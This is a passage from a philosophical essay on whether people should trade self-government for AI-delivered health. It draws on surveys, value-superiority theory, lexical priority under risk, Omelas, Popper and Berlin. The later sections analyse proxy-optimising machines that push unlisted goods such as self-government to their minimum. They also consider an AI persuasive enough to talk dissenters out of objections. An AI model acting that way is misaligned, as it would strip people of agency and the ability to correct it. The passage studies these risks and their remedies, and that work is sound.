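Researchers have surveyed people about life extension, which is closer to what medicine might provide. In 2013, the Pew Research Center asked about 2,000 American adults whether they would want treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120. Of these, 56% said no and 38% said yes, although 68% thought that most other people would want the treatments. Their median ideal lifespan was 90 years, about a decade longer than US life expectancy at the time.

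In *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (2016), Yael Donner and colleagues asked a thousand people how long they would want to live if they were guaranteed good mental and physical health. About four in five wanted to reach 120 or more, and many wanted no limit. Two of the researchers have founded longevity companies, but their result makes sense, because Pew's respondents had to guess what condition they would be in, and many may have imagined forty extra years in a nursing home. Enthusiasm falls when the offer is more extreme. In *Who Wants to Live Forever?* (2021), Michael Barnett and Jessica Helphrey asked 911 adults about a treatment that would let them live forever at an age of their choice. About a third would take it, somewhat more would not, and the rest were unsure.

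People are also selective about what they would hand over to AI. In June 2025, Pew surveyed about 5,000 Americans on what role AI should play in various tasks. About two-thirds thought it should have at least a small role in developing new medicines. A similar share thought it should have no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and nearly three-quarters wanted it to have none in advising people about their faith in God. About half expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Pew did not ask whether respondents would still want AI's help with medicine if they also had to accept its involvement in these personal matters.

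### Prices that nobody will name

Many people refuse to consider a choice between a cure and their freedom or faith. The American psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied such refusals. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), which he wrote with four colleagues, calls a trade-off taboo if it sets something sacred, such as a child's life, against something ordinary, such as money, and tragic if both sides are sacred.

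In one experiment, people read about a hospital administrator called Robert, who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on equipment and salaries. They thought badly of him if he let the boy die, but they also thought less of him for saving the boy if he had taken a long time to decide. When Robert instead had to choose which of two sick children would receive the only liver, they thought better of him if he took a long time. People apparently judge others for even considering certain trades, whatever they finally choose. Someone who tells a researcher that she would never trade her soul for anything may therefore mean it, or she may be showing that she is not the kind of person who would consider it.

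Tetlock also found that many of these refusals can be overcome. About 40% of the people who opposed a market in human organs relented when he asked them to suppose that it was the only way to save certain lives, and that the poor would have help to buy organs and protection from having to sell them. In another experiment, people objected to officials' limits on spending for a toxic-waste clean-up when they learned that the officials had weighed lives against money. They objected less when the officials said only that they had considered everything and done what was morally right.

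The opponents of organ sales had reason to reconsider because they had learned something relevant, but the people who forgave the officials knew less about the same decision. They would presumably have objected again if someone had told them the rest.

Anyone who wants a particular answer about the bargain can exploit this through the wording of the question. "Would you give up your freedom for a comfortable life?" describes a taboo trade-off, and most people will say no. "Would you let a machine run things if it meant that no child ever died of malaria?" describes a tragic one, and many will hesitate. The second question is more accurate about the gains, because the bargain offers lives as well as comfort, but it omits whether people could ever overrule the machine. A fair question would mention both the lives saved and the loss of control, and people would need more time to answer it than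 a telephone survey allows.

### When the change produces the approval

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the government has already altered the people who approve of it. The World State grows embryos in bottles and stunts those it intends for menial work. It plays lessons to sleeping children until they love the place in life it has chosen for them, and it gives adults a drug called soma for any sadness that remains. This is not quite the bargain, since people still die, usually at about sixty, and live in a rigid caste system. But almost everyone is content. Mustapha Mond, one of the ten men who rule the world, explains that people get what they want and never want what they can't get.

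The heroine, Lenina, says she is glad she isn't an Epsilon, the lowest caste. Her companion Henry answers that if she were one, her conditioning would have made her just as thankful not to be a Beta or an Alpha. He is right. Lenina would be glad of her life in any caste, so her gladness is no evidence that her caste is better than the others. Henry doesn't intend it, but his point is also a reason not to rely on his own good opinion of the World State.

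The American philosopher L. A. Paul describes a less sinister version of the problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Suppose you could become a vampire, and all your friends who have done so say that it is marvellous and that no human could understand it. They may be right, or becoming vampires may have given them a taste for being vampires, and you cannot find out which without becoming one yourself.

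Upbringing also shapes the judgment of people who have not been altered. In Huxley's novel, John grew up outside the World State, on a reservation in New Mexico, and he claims the right to be unhappy. When Mond points out that this includes the right to cancer, hunger and lice, John accepts them all. But he learned on the reservation to admire men who bore a whipping in silence, and he later whips himself and finally hangs himself. In a foreword of 1946, Huxley regretted giving him only two options, both of them mad. Those of us who read the novel also grew up among people who expected to die and to work for a living, and we learned to make the best of it. If Lenina's conditioning discredits her approval of her world, our upbringing casts some doubt on our preference for ours.

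Approval before a change can justify different things from approval after it. An informed adult who agrees beforehand permits others to do something that would otherwise wrong her, but she cannot give that permission for her neighbour or for people not yet born. Her agreement also doesn't show that she has correctly predicted how she will feel. Jason Riis, George Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, asked kidney patients on dialysis and healthy people to record their moods at random moments for a week. The patients were about as happy as the healthy people, who had expected such patients to be much less happy. A person who refuses the bargain because she thinks she could not bear to be useless might be making the same kind of error.

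Later approval can correct such errors if it comes from seeing how things turned out. Many people feared in vitro fertilisation before the first baby conceived that way, Louise Brown, was born in 1978. She was healthy, and public opinion became much more favourable. That approval was good evidence because people would surely have kept their fears if she had been born ill. If an AI removed a woman's capacity for regret, her lack of regret would show only that the procedure had worked.

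Most changes fall between these extremes. A patient whose depression has lifted sees everything more favourably, partly because of the drug, but she can still complain about its side effects, and many patients stop taking it. Her approval therefore counts for more than Lenina's. A system could get honest answers only if it left people as able to be dissatisfied with it as they were before, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to end all suffering.

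People's approval affects how others may treat them, even when it doesn't justify what has already been done to them. Suppose rebels captured the World State and found a way to reverse its citizens' conditioning. The citizens' contentment would not excuse what the State had done to them as embryos in bottles. But they would be the ones to suffer if the rebels forced them to change, and it would be wrong to ignore their wishes just because somebody had manufactured them.

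John Stuart Mill thought the better of two pleasures was the one that nearly everyone who had experienced both would prefer. Asking such people is sensible for any change that can be reversed, but they may disagree with each other. *Misremembering Colostomies?* (Smith et al., 2006) found that current colostomy patients rated life with a colostomy more highly than former patients did, though both groups had lived with and without one. Perhaps the former patients had forgotten how well they coped, or perhaps the current ones had stopped noticing what they were missing.

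### What a choice can prove

A mathematical result gives reason for caution about inferring what people prefer from what they choose, as economists often do. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that nobody can learn both what a person wants and how rational she is just by observing her, without making some assumption about how she ought to behave. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), a call for research on how AI may alter what people want, draws on their proof. For example, someone who sees a student refuse Nozick's machine can't tell from the refusal alone whether she values reality and is acting sensibly, or cares only about pleasure and has status quo bias.

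De Brigard and Weijers narrowed down the possible explanations for people's choices by changing the offer, but no experiment can show whether those choices are justified. If a woman would rather have her own husband than a better simulated one, deciding whether her loyalty is a bias or one of the things she rightly values requires an argument about love.

Better experiments could at least give the choices real consequences. In *Red or Blue Pill?*, Arrieta and Bolte (2023) registered a plan for one that used money. Participants would choose for a man called Alex, who prefers books with handwritten notes from their authors to copies with fake notes, but could never tell which he had received. They would say how much of a surprise bonus Alex should lose so that he got the real notes. Anyone willing to take five dollars from him for a difference he will never notice must think that something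 matters to him besides his experiences. But this choice is very different from one between a cure for death and the power to govern oneself.

Nozick did not think that choices create value. In 1989 he wrote that connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it is important. On this view, if everyone came to prefer the tank, connection to reality would still be just as valuable, but people would no longer recognize its value. A hedonist can likewise say that people who refuse the tank are missing something good, so neither side has to change its view because of what most people choose.

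People's choices have a different kind of authority when the question is what others may do to them. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that would save his life, and doctors must respect his decision even if they are certain he is mistaken. His refusal doesn't show that transfusions are harmful. Similarly, if nine people in ten voted to accept the bargain, they would show that they were willing to accept it for themselves, but not that it was worth what they would give up, or that they had the right to accept it for the tenth.

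## Can anything be so precious that no amount of relief makes up for losing it?

A majority that voted for the bargain would be making a terrible mistake if it meant losing something worth more than any amount of relief, and many critics believe it would. But when they say that freedom or the soul is beyond price, they may mean that nobody may trade it, that it outranks every other good, or that nobody can compare it with other goods at all. Only some of these claims give people a reason to refuse the bargain.

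### Dignity, higher pleasures and things nobody can rank

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant distinguished things that have a price, which something else could replace, from things that have dignity, which nothing else could replace. A new barn can compensate a farmer for one that burned down, but another child can't make up for the death of her son.

Dignity in this sense mainly concerns how people may treat one another, and it rules out using anyone merely as a means. It isn't a quantity that one world could have more of than another. Everybody has it, including both a woman who might lose control of her life and a boy who will die of malaria if she keeps that control. Dignity is a strong objection to a system that tricked or forced people into the exchange, but it doesn't establish that she may keep her independence if he will die as a result.

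In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill ranks pleasures by asking people who know both. In the stricter form of his test, one pleasure is of higher quality if they would not give it up "for any quantity of the other pleasure". He was comparing pleasures of the intellect and imagination with those of the body. But the test compares pleasures with other pleasures, while the bargain offers relief from pain. Someone who would not give up poetry for any amount of good food might give it up to end her child's cancer.

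In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that some goods are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist may be an example. If they were equally good, a small pay rise for the lawyer would make law the better career, but it doesn't seem to. Raz also thought that refusing certain trades can be part of valuing something properly. A man might leave his wife for a month to earn good money abroad, yet be indignant if a stranger offered him the same sum just to stay away from her. Tetlock might call the stranger's offer a taboo trade-off. Raz did not conclude from the man's indignation that companionship is worth more than money.

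Ruth Chang thinks many of these goods can be compared. Mozart was far more creative than a dreadful painter. If we imagine a series of slightly better painters, ending with Michelangelo, it is hard to believe that one small improvement makes comparison with Mozart impossible. But Mozart and Michelangelo don't seem exactly equal, and neither seems better. Chang says they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

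Neither incomparability nor parity helps the critic much, because the critic needs the stronger claim that freedom is superior. If freedom and the end of disease are incomparable, losing freedom does not outweigh ending disease, and reasonable people could choose either. If a free life and a healthier, machine-guided one are on a par, a large enough gain in health could still make the guided life better.

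### What it means for one good to be superior

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) distinguish two versions of this claim in *Value Superiority*. Suppose A and B are goods, and more of either is always better.

- A is strongly superior to B if one A is better than *n* Bs, however large *n* is.
- A is weakly superior to B if there is some number *m* such that *m* As are better than *n* Bs, however large *n* is.

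Enough of one good can usually make up for losing another. Someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen would probably change her mind if the Copenhagen trip were long enough. But the philosopher W. D. Ross thought that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue. Derek Parfit claimed that a century of ecstasy would be a better life than an eternity whose only pleasures were muzak and potatoes, even if every day of that eternity were worth living. A critic of the bargain might say that a lifetime of making one's own decisions is better than any number of cured headaches.

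### From a self-governed life to a headache

This claim is harder to maintain than it looks. We can build a series of goods that begins with sixty years in which a woman governs her own life, followed by fifty-nine such years, then fifty-eight, and so on down to one. The time then shrinks by a month at a time to one month, by a day at a time to one day, and by an hour at a time to one hour. The last good is an hour's relief from a mild headache. Each of these 124 goods seems only a little better than the next.

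At every step, two instances of the lesser good seem to make up for one of the greater. It is better for two people to have fifty-nine years of freedom than for one to have sixty. It also seems better to relieve two people's headaches for an hour than to let one person make her own decisions for that hour. If this holds at all 123 steps, 2¹²³ hours of relief, or about 10³⁷, would make up for a whole self-governed life. Nobody could provide that many hours, but superiority requires that no number be enough. If some steps needed a million instances of the lesser good instead of two, the total would be larger but still finite.

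This multiplication relies on a principle that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call Independence. Roughly, replacing one thing with another that is at least as good never makes a larger whole worse. People who reject Independence can hold that each additional good of the same kind adds less than the one before. *Millian Superiorities* gives a deliberately artificial example in which the first unit of each of three goods is worth 5, 3 and 2, and each further unit of the same good adds half as much as the last. In the table, a decade of self-government stands for the middle good.

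| Good | One | Two | Three | However many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A self-governed life | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | Less than 10 |
| A self-governed decade | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | Less than 6 |
| Relief from a headache | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | Less than 4 |

One life is worth 5, which is more than any number of headache cures, because their total value never reaches 4. But no good in the table is strongly superior to the one just below it, because enough decades are worth more than one life, and enough cures are worth more than one decade. So strong superiority can hold between the first and last goods in a series without holding between any two neighboring goods.

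Weak superiority, by contrast, appears in the table, where two lives are better than any number of decades and two decades are better than any number of cures. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that something like this must happen in any such series, as long as we can rank every amount of every good consistently.

If ten self-governed lives are better than any number of headache cures, then the long series, which has headache cures at the bottom, must contain a first good of which no amount is as good as those ten lives. Some amount of the good just above it, perhaps a trillion units, must be at least as good as the ten lives. Since the ten lives are better than any amount of the lower good, the trillion units are too. That makes the upper good weakly superior to the lower one. The critic might have to say, for instance, that enough 23-year stretches of freedom are better than any number of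 22-year stretches.

### Can the critic live with the break?

According to Knutsson (2016), Arrhenius finds such a break between neighbouring goods implausible, while Rabinowicz is not worried about it. The table gives Rabinowicz some support, since a good worth 3 is weakly superior to one worth 2, which isn't a dramatic difference. But this result depends on counting each cure for less than the one before, although the third person's headache hurts as much as the first's. Discounting cures in this way would be monstrous if the patients were dying children, though it may be tolerable for headaches.

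A critic might instead say where the break comes and why. Justin Klocksiem believes that there is a threshold between mere discomfort, such as a mosquito bite, and real pain, such as a broken bone. Dale Dorsey explains superiority by the importance of people's life projects. Freedom might be precious because it lets a woman raise a family or write a history of her town, and the break would come where the time becomes too short for any such project. But it is hard to believe that a difference of one year, or one day, could matter so much. Mozaffar Qizilbash seems to reply that the line is vague, like the line between serious and minor illness. If vagueness means that we cannot rank every amount of every good, the proof shows only that there is some amount of one good that no amount of its neighbour is *better* than.

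Erik Carlson denies that small steps alone could lead from an impoverished life to a very good one. He thinks a very good life needs most of the goods on a list that includes friendship, knowledge, freedom and beauty. At least one step must therefore add a new kind of good, and that need not be a small improvement. In the series above, the only obvious change of kind comes at the last step, where an hour of freedom gives way to relief from a headache. That is an odd place for a large difference in value, because an hour is too short for most of what makes freedom valuable. Carlson could place the large difference earlier, where the period of freedom becomes too short for a friendship or for developing a talent.

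This is the most convincing reply, but it implies that freedom is valuable largely as part of a whole life, which children who die of malaria never have. So even if sixty years of freedom are better than any number of cured headaches, they need not be better than the lives the bargain would save, because the supposedly superior good is at stake in those lives too.

Some philosophers distrust all judgements of this kind, because nobody can picture a trillion headaches. Parfit answered that we don't have to imagine very large numbers to understand the claim that no number would be enough. That seems right, but we can understand the claim and still lack good reason to believe it.

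### When the precious thing is only at risk

People deciding whether to adopt a new technology rarely know what they will lose by adopting it. Suppose a medical system would save five million lives a year but has a one in a billion chance of ending human self-government. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that anyone who thinks one good always takes priority over all others has three natural answers to such a case, all of them bad.

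One answer is that no risk to the superior good is acceptable. People would then have to refuse the system and let five million die every year. Huemer applies the same reasoning to Parfit's suggestion that the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, outweigh any quantity of lesser goods. Almost anyone has a tiny chance of producing a masterpiece if someone pays for lessons, so Parfit's suggestion seems to imply that all charitable money should go to art and none to people whose lives are barely worth living.

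Another answer is that the superior good comes first only when its loss is certain. But almost nothing is certain, so its priority would almost never affect a real decision.

The remaining answer is to set a limit, perhaps a 1% chance of losing self-government. Suppose two systems each have an independent 0.9% chance of ending it, and each would save millions. Under the limit, people may adopt each system whether or not they adopt the other. But the two together carry a risk of about 1.8%, so people may not adopt both. A hundred such systems would carry a risk of about 60%. If the limit applied instead to the total risk, whether a hospital could buy a system might depend on what hospitals in other countries had already bought. Huemer finds the same absurdity in criminal trials, where each jury would need stronger proof of guilt because earlier juries had risked convicting innocent people.

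Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, tries to find a better answer, though he doesn't argue that any good really does come first. He starts from the view that a death is worse than any number of mild headaches. Treating death as infinitely bad would be a mistake, because a doctor would then have to consider medicines with a 20%, a 1% and a one in a hundred million chance of killing the patient equally bad. Any fraction of infinity is still infinite. Smith instead scores deaths and headaches separately and uses the headaches only to break ties, just as words in a dictionary are sorted by their second letter only when their first letters match. This lets the doctor choose the safest medicine, but it also forbids anyone from driving to the pharmacy to buy a friend painkillers, since the drive might kill someone.

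To allow the drive, Smith lets people ignore extremely small risks, as *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) had already proposed. He admits that this makes the theory unstable. Whether a risk is small enough to ignore can depend on how finely one describes the possible outcomes. If someone takes a pill from a pile of a hundred million, each pill has only a one in a hundred million chance of being the one taken. A rule that ignored every outcome that unlikely would leave nothing to consider, even though the person is certain to take a pill. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that combining superiority with ignoring small probabilities leads to the "Preposterous Conclusion" that near-certain hell for any number of people is better than near-certain heaven.

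*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* defends the priority of lives over headaches within ordinary decision theory. Smith explains that one way to do this is to count each headache for less than the last. If the first headache scores −1, the second −½, the third −¼ and so on, no number of headaches is as bad as a death that scores −2. A one in a hundred million chance of death scores only −0.00000002, so driving to the pharmacy is fine. But Smith objects that this places different values on different people's well-being, an objection one might also make to the table of lives and decades.

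Huemer would give up the idea that any one good always takes priority over all others. If losing self-government were as bad as a billion deaths, a one in a billion chance of losing it would count as one death, so people could accept the system that saved five million lives. Freedom could then matter enormously without making every other consideration irrelevant. But this approach gives no way to choose the figure of a billion, the same difficulty Hammerton raised about Bostrom's trade between pleasure and meaning.

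### If extreme suffering comes first

Defenders of the bargain can also claim that one thing outranks everything else. Knutsson lists David Pearce among the philosophers who think some suffering is so bad that no good can outweigh it. Jamie Mayerfeld holds at least a narrower view, that lifelong bliss for any number of people could not make up for one person's lifelong torture. If Pearce is right, a system that ended such suffering would be worth the loss of every *good* the bargain's critics want to protect.

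*The weight of suffering* (2022) presents an argument for this kind of view. One premise is that adding a happy population, however large, makes the world worse if enough lives that are not worth living come with it, even if those lives are only slightly bad. The other is that some amount of terrible suffering is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. Replacing the slightly bad lives with that suffering would therefore make the world worse still, so no amount of happiness could make up for the suffering.

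The first premise is easy to accept, so the argument depends mainly on the second. That premise is itself a claim of superiority, and critics can test it with a series running from torture down to mild discomfort.

Risk is also a problem for this view. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Infinite dust specks are worse than one torture* asks whether anyone would prefer ten years of annoying pain to a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of a tenth of a second of excruciating pain. Hardly anyone would. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical priority in practice* disputes a related objection, that prioritizing extreme suffering would restrict us to an implausibly narrow range of work. Schools and stable governments may well prevent torture too, so this objection can probably be answered. But that does not make it more reasonable to accept ten years of pain to avoid so small a risk.

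In 1958, the philosopher Ninian Smart pointed out that a ruler who cared only about minimising suffering would have a duty to destroy humanity, if he could do it instantly and painlessly. Pearce replies that people could not plan or carry this out painlessly. His reply is less reassuring if the planner is a machine that could end all disease. The bargain rules out extermination by definition, but a theory that recommended it would be dangerous to build into such a machine.

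Nobody can consistently put both preserving freedom and preventing suffering first. Suppose that losing human self-government is worse than any amount of torture, and that some amount of torture is worse than any other loss. Then losing self-government and that amount of torture would each be worse than the other, which is impossible. The same contradiction follows from the weaker claims that *enough* lost freedom is worse than any amount of torture and that *enough* torture is worse than any amount of lost freedom.

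People can avoid the contradiction by limiting what each claim covers. They might hold that freedom outranks any amount of comfort, and that torture outweighs any amount of pleasure. These beliefs are compatible, but neither applies to a choice between freedom and preventing torture. Or they might think that freedom and preventing torture both outrank everything else but can't be compared with each other. Then their view doesn't determine which to choose when the two conflict, as they do in the bargain.

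If either freedom or the relief of suffering always comes first, even a tiny change in risk can decide the choice between them. Someone who always puts freedom first must refuse a system that would end all torture but has a one in a billion chance of taking control. Someone who always puts the relief of suffering first must hand over control to reduce one person's chance of being tortured by one in a billion. Most people would reject both decisions, which is a good reason to think that neither value always comes first, however much weight each deserves.

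### Ivan's child and the city of Omelas

Before telling his story about the Grand Inquisitor, Ivan Karamazov asks his brother Alyosha to imagine designing a world in which people will finally be happy and at peace. To build it, Alyosha must torture one small child to death. Ivan asks whether he would agree to build it on those terms, and Alyosha quietly says he would not.

Ursula K. Le Guin describes a similar arrangement in "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973). The happiness of the city of Omelas depends on the misery of one child, who sits hungry and filthy in a locked cellar. Nobody may even say a kind word to the child. Everyone in the city knows this, and most come to accept it. A few walk away, each alone, and never return, but the child stays in the cellar.

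In these stories, the torture of a child comes with an unfair distribution, because one person does all the suffering and others get the benefits. Our reaction to them therefore may not show that torturing a child is too bad for any amount of happiness to outweigh. Suppose Omelas has a million inhabitants and the child would spend ten years in the cellar. If the inhabitants could divide this time equally, each would spend a little over five minutes there, and few would refuse. The city would be just as happy, and the total time in the cellar would be the same. The original arrangement is worse partly because ten years there would ruin a life, which five minutes would not do, and partly because the people who enjoy the happiness don't suffer for it themselves.

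Ivan therefore doesn't need to believe that a child's suffering is superior in the technical sense. He could say, with Kant, that nobody may use a child this way, however much good it would do. Even Mayerfeld's claim about torture and bliss compares one person's suffering with *other* people's happiness. It leaves open whether a person could reasonably accept terrible pain for the sake of her own future, as some patients do when they agree to a painful treatment.

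The basic version of the bargain resembles the shared cellar more than the original cellar, since the people who lose their agency also escape disease and death. A woman who gives up her agency by accepting the system's guidance is cured in return, so nobody has sacrificed her for someone else. Ivan's objection would apply if the system had to experiment on unwilling people to find its cures, or if it kept one group under strict control so that everybody else could live freely.

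But real gains and losses would not fall equally. The boy with malaria would gain almost everything from the bargain, while a healthy woman in a rich democracy might lose a good deal of freedom and gain only some extra years that she did not especially want. She can complain if he has the system imposed on her, since she loses freedom so that he can be cured, but if she and her neighbours reject it, he can complain that they are letting him die to stay free. Unlike the people of Omelas, they did not cause his suffering, and their freedom does not depend on it. Still, if the system were his only chance, they could not defend their refusal just by saying that nothing makes up for losing freedom, because he would lose his own freedom by dying.

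## Must the loss come with the goods?

The interests of the healthy woman and the boy with malaria conflict only if curing him requires her to lose self-government. Most cures have not required such a loss. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, which killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and nobody had to give up self-government to get it, though Victorian Britain did fine parents who refused it for their children. But the bargain promises far more than one vaccine, and there are political and technical reasons to fear that anything powerful enough to deliver it would also take something away.

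### The political case against perfection

In *Utopia and Violence*, the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper (1948) traced the danger to a mistaken idea of rational action. An action is rational if it serves some end, so reformers may conclude that they must describe the ideal society before working towards it. But no science can tell people which ideal to choose. Those who disagree about it are like followers of rival religions, and argument will not always reconcile them, so the planners have to win over their opponents or crush them. They also have to stop people from changing their minds during the years of work, because a new ideal might mean that every step so far had led the wrong way. Popper concluded that planners would turn to violence, in which he included propaganda and the suppression of criticism.

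A very capable AI might not need prisons to deal with dissent. If it could do a century's work in ten years, as Amodei guessed for medicine, people would have less time to change their minds. If it was persuasive enough, it could also talk them out of their objections. This would not have reassured Popper, who valued discussion in which each side accepts that it may be wrong and can learn from the other. Nobody could have that kind of discussion with a machine that was certain to win.

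He accepted ambitious reform. He advised people to fight concrete evils, for example by building hospitals or guaranteeing everybody a minimum income, and to leave happiness to private effort. He thought people could agree about evils more easily than about ideals, because those who suffer from an evil can describe it to others. By this standard, a government should try to end malaria. Whether it should try to end all suffering is more doubtful, since people disagree about whether grief is an evil, and whether it should try to end inequality depends on the kind of inequality.

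A long enough series of concrete reforms could lead to the same world as a blueprint, but people can look at the results of each reform before deciding whether to attempt the next. An AI that carried out the whole series by itself would take away that opportunity, even if Popper would have approved of every reform.

Isaiah Berlin, a British philosopher, doubted that a perfect society was possible even if nobody resisted it. In "On the Pursuit of the Ideal", an address printed in The New York Review of Books in 1988, he recalled that he had once believed, like most of the great philosophers, that the true answers to moral questions must fit together like a jigsaw. Reading Machiavelli shook this belief. Machiavelli admired the courage and pride of ancient Rome, and pointed out that nobody could build a state like it from people with the Christian virtues of humility and acceptance of suffering.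 Berlin came to think that many things people rightly value conflict in this way. A judge who always gives people exactly what they deserve can never be merciful, and "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs". He considered it a conceptual truth that some great goods cannot exist together, and thought that anyone who promised a world with all of them would have to mean something different by the words for those goods.

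If Berlin was right, some losses are constitutive, and no AI could design a world without them. But he did not show that every pair of goods conflicts, and a rich enough world would remove some of the conflicts he described. One of his examples is an artist who creates a masterpiece while his family lives in squalor. Machines could lift the family out of poverty, but the family would still hardly see him, because he cannot spend the same evening in his studio and at home. Health and self-government conflict only in some circumstances. An epidemic may force a government to choose between lives and liberties, but a vaccine that everyone wants to take would save lives without restricting anyone's freedom.

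So Berlin's argument rules out a perfect world, but not one where people have far less disease and still govern themselves. He would probably have welcomed that world, because he thought the first duty of public life was to avoid extreme suffering, and that compromise could soften people's other conflicts.

Berlin also warned that people who believe in a perfect and permanent solution will think any sacrifice justified, because any number of victims can seem worthwhile if society will then be happy for ever. He thought Lenin and Mao had reasoned this way about breaking eggs to make an omelette, but they broke the eggs and never produced the omelette. The bargain assumes that the promised good will come, but anyone who offered it in real life would be asking people to accept the loss before they could see the good arrive.

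### What happens to goods that nobody lists

A human dictator shares most of his subjects' tastes. He gets bored, enjoys company and wants other people to admire his monuments. In "Value is Fragile" (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a machine might share nearly all our values and still ruin everything because it lacked one. If it cared about everything except real novelty, it might have people relive one splendid hour for ever, feeling each time that it was new. A machine that lacked only our concern for experience might fill the universe with brilliant discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky is not sure this is possible.

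He claims only that *some* single omissions would make the future worthless. The loss of all conscious experience is a convincing example, but the loss of self-government is less convincing, because a world where people still had friends, music and children would be worth something even without it. A critic of the bargain therefore needs a separate argument that losing agency would ruin all the other goods.

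Yudkowsky's examples don't explain why a machine would destroy a good that it merely ignored. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, a person wants a machine to improve the world but cannot list everything she cares about. She therefore gives it a proxy, a measurable target that stands in for what she really values. The model assumes that:

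- more of any good is always better for her, and small changes in a good make only small differences to its value and its cost;
- the goods compete for limited resources, so beyond some point the world can contain more of one only if it contains less of another;
- each good has a minimum below which it cannot fall;
- the proxy counts only some of the goods, more of these always means a higher score, and the machine keeps going until it can raise its score no further.

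If the machine then settles on a final state of the world, every good missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. If a missing good were above its minimum, the machine could give up a little of it, use the resources to produce more of a good in the proxy, and raise its score, so the state would not be final.

Suppose a woman cares only about her health and her self-government, and there are ten units of resources to divide between them. The value of her life is the square root of the units spent on health plus the square root of the units spent on self-government, so each further unit spent on either adds less than the one before. She begins with four units on each, which leaves two unused, and tells a machine to improve her health.

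| Health | Self-government | Value if we add the square roots | Value if we multiply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 | 4.90 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 | 4.58 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 4.00 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 0.00 |

The first two units of health take nothing from her self-government, and her life gets better. Every unit after that comes out of her self-government. The sum of the square roots then falls slowly at first and is back to 4 when she has nine units of health. The last step lowers it by 0.84, nearly twice what she gained from the spare units. If she had judged the machine by its early results, she would have been delighted with it. The best division was five units of each, worth 4.47, but the machine never passes through it.

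Multiplying the square roots gives a simple version of Yudkowsky's claim, because no amount of health can then make up for having no self-government. In both columns, though, the woman should have stopped the machine at six and four.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the damage can be unlimited if two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or terrible, and at least one missing good must be able to fall far enough. The person's life then ends up below any level we choose, however the machine goes about its task. The woman in the example avoids unlimited damage because her self-government cannot fall below zero. Some real goods, such as trust between neighbours, have no obvious lower limit, since trust can turn into hatred.

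The conclusion depends heavily on the goods competing. In a machine's calculations, health and self-government would compete more often than one might expect, because people who are free to smoke, ride motorbikes and refuse vaccines will on average be a little less healthy than people who are not. Williamson's humanoids reasoned in much this way. The conclusion also requires that no amount of a good is ever enough for the machine, which was true of the humanoids too.

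Leo XIV gives a related warning in paragraph 112 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, that when efficiency becomes the ultimate measure of value, people are tempted to see themselves as "a project to be optimized" instead of as persons called to relationship and communion. Part of his worry fits the theorem. Efficiency is easier to measure than friendship, so a society that pursued only efficiency might keep taking time from friendship until very little was left.

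But adding friendship to the list would not satisfy the Pope, who objects to making efficiency the *ultimate* measure. A man who rings his mother because an app shows his relationship score falling has begun to treat her as part of a project, even if the score recovers and she enjoys the call. A doctor, though, can work hard to lower a patient's blood pressure without supposing that nothing else about the patient matters, so the Pope's objection leaves plenty of room for efficiency in hospitals.

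### Giving the machine better instructions

An obvious remedy is to count more goods. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) proposes judging economies by how well they help people flourish, and counts health, agency, relationships and meaning among the things that matter. Below critical thresholds, gains in one of these could not compensate for losses in another. If the woman set a threshold of three units for self-government, the machine would stop at seven and three, which is worth 4.38, still better than where she began.

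Somebody has to choose the threshold, though, and anything missing from the longer list would still fall to its minimum. Goods on the list are also hard to measure. If the machine judged self-government by election turnout, it could raise its score by fining people who didn't vote. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that anyone could complete the list, because people rely on many values without being aware of them. King Midas, for example, did not think to exclude food when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.

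Machines might instead learn what people value. Heylighen argues that language models already do, because they absorb people's unstated values along with their knowledge from an enormous amount of human writing. Almost any chatbot, for example, can explain why Midas would regret his wish. This answers the fear that a machine would misunderstand us better than it answers the fear that a machine would understand us and do something else. Heylighen thinks the real challenge is making sure that models apply the ethical values they have learned. He adds that they have no goals of their own, but the AI in the bargain acts without waiting for instructions.

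Human writing also records our disagreements. An AI trained on the writings of both Pearce and the Pope could describe what each of them thinks about grief, but it would still have to side with one of them if it set out to end all suffering. Ruan points out another difficulty, that an AI can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell would restrict what the machine may change. If it had to leave every unlisted good unchanged, it would use the two spare units and stop at six units of health and four of self-government. That guarantees an improvement, but it is hard to tell a machine to protect things that nobody has thought of. People could also keep revising the proxy as they saw the results. Once the woman's health had improved, she could tell the machine to work on her self-government. If she combined the two methods, she would eventually reach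 five units of each.

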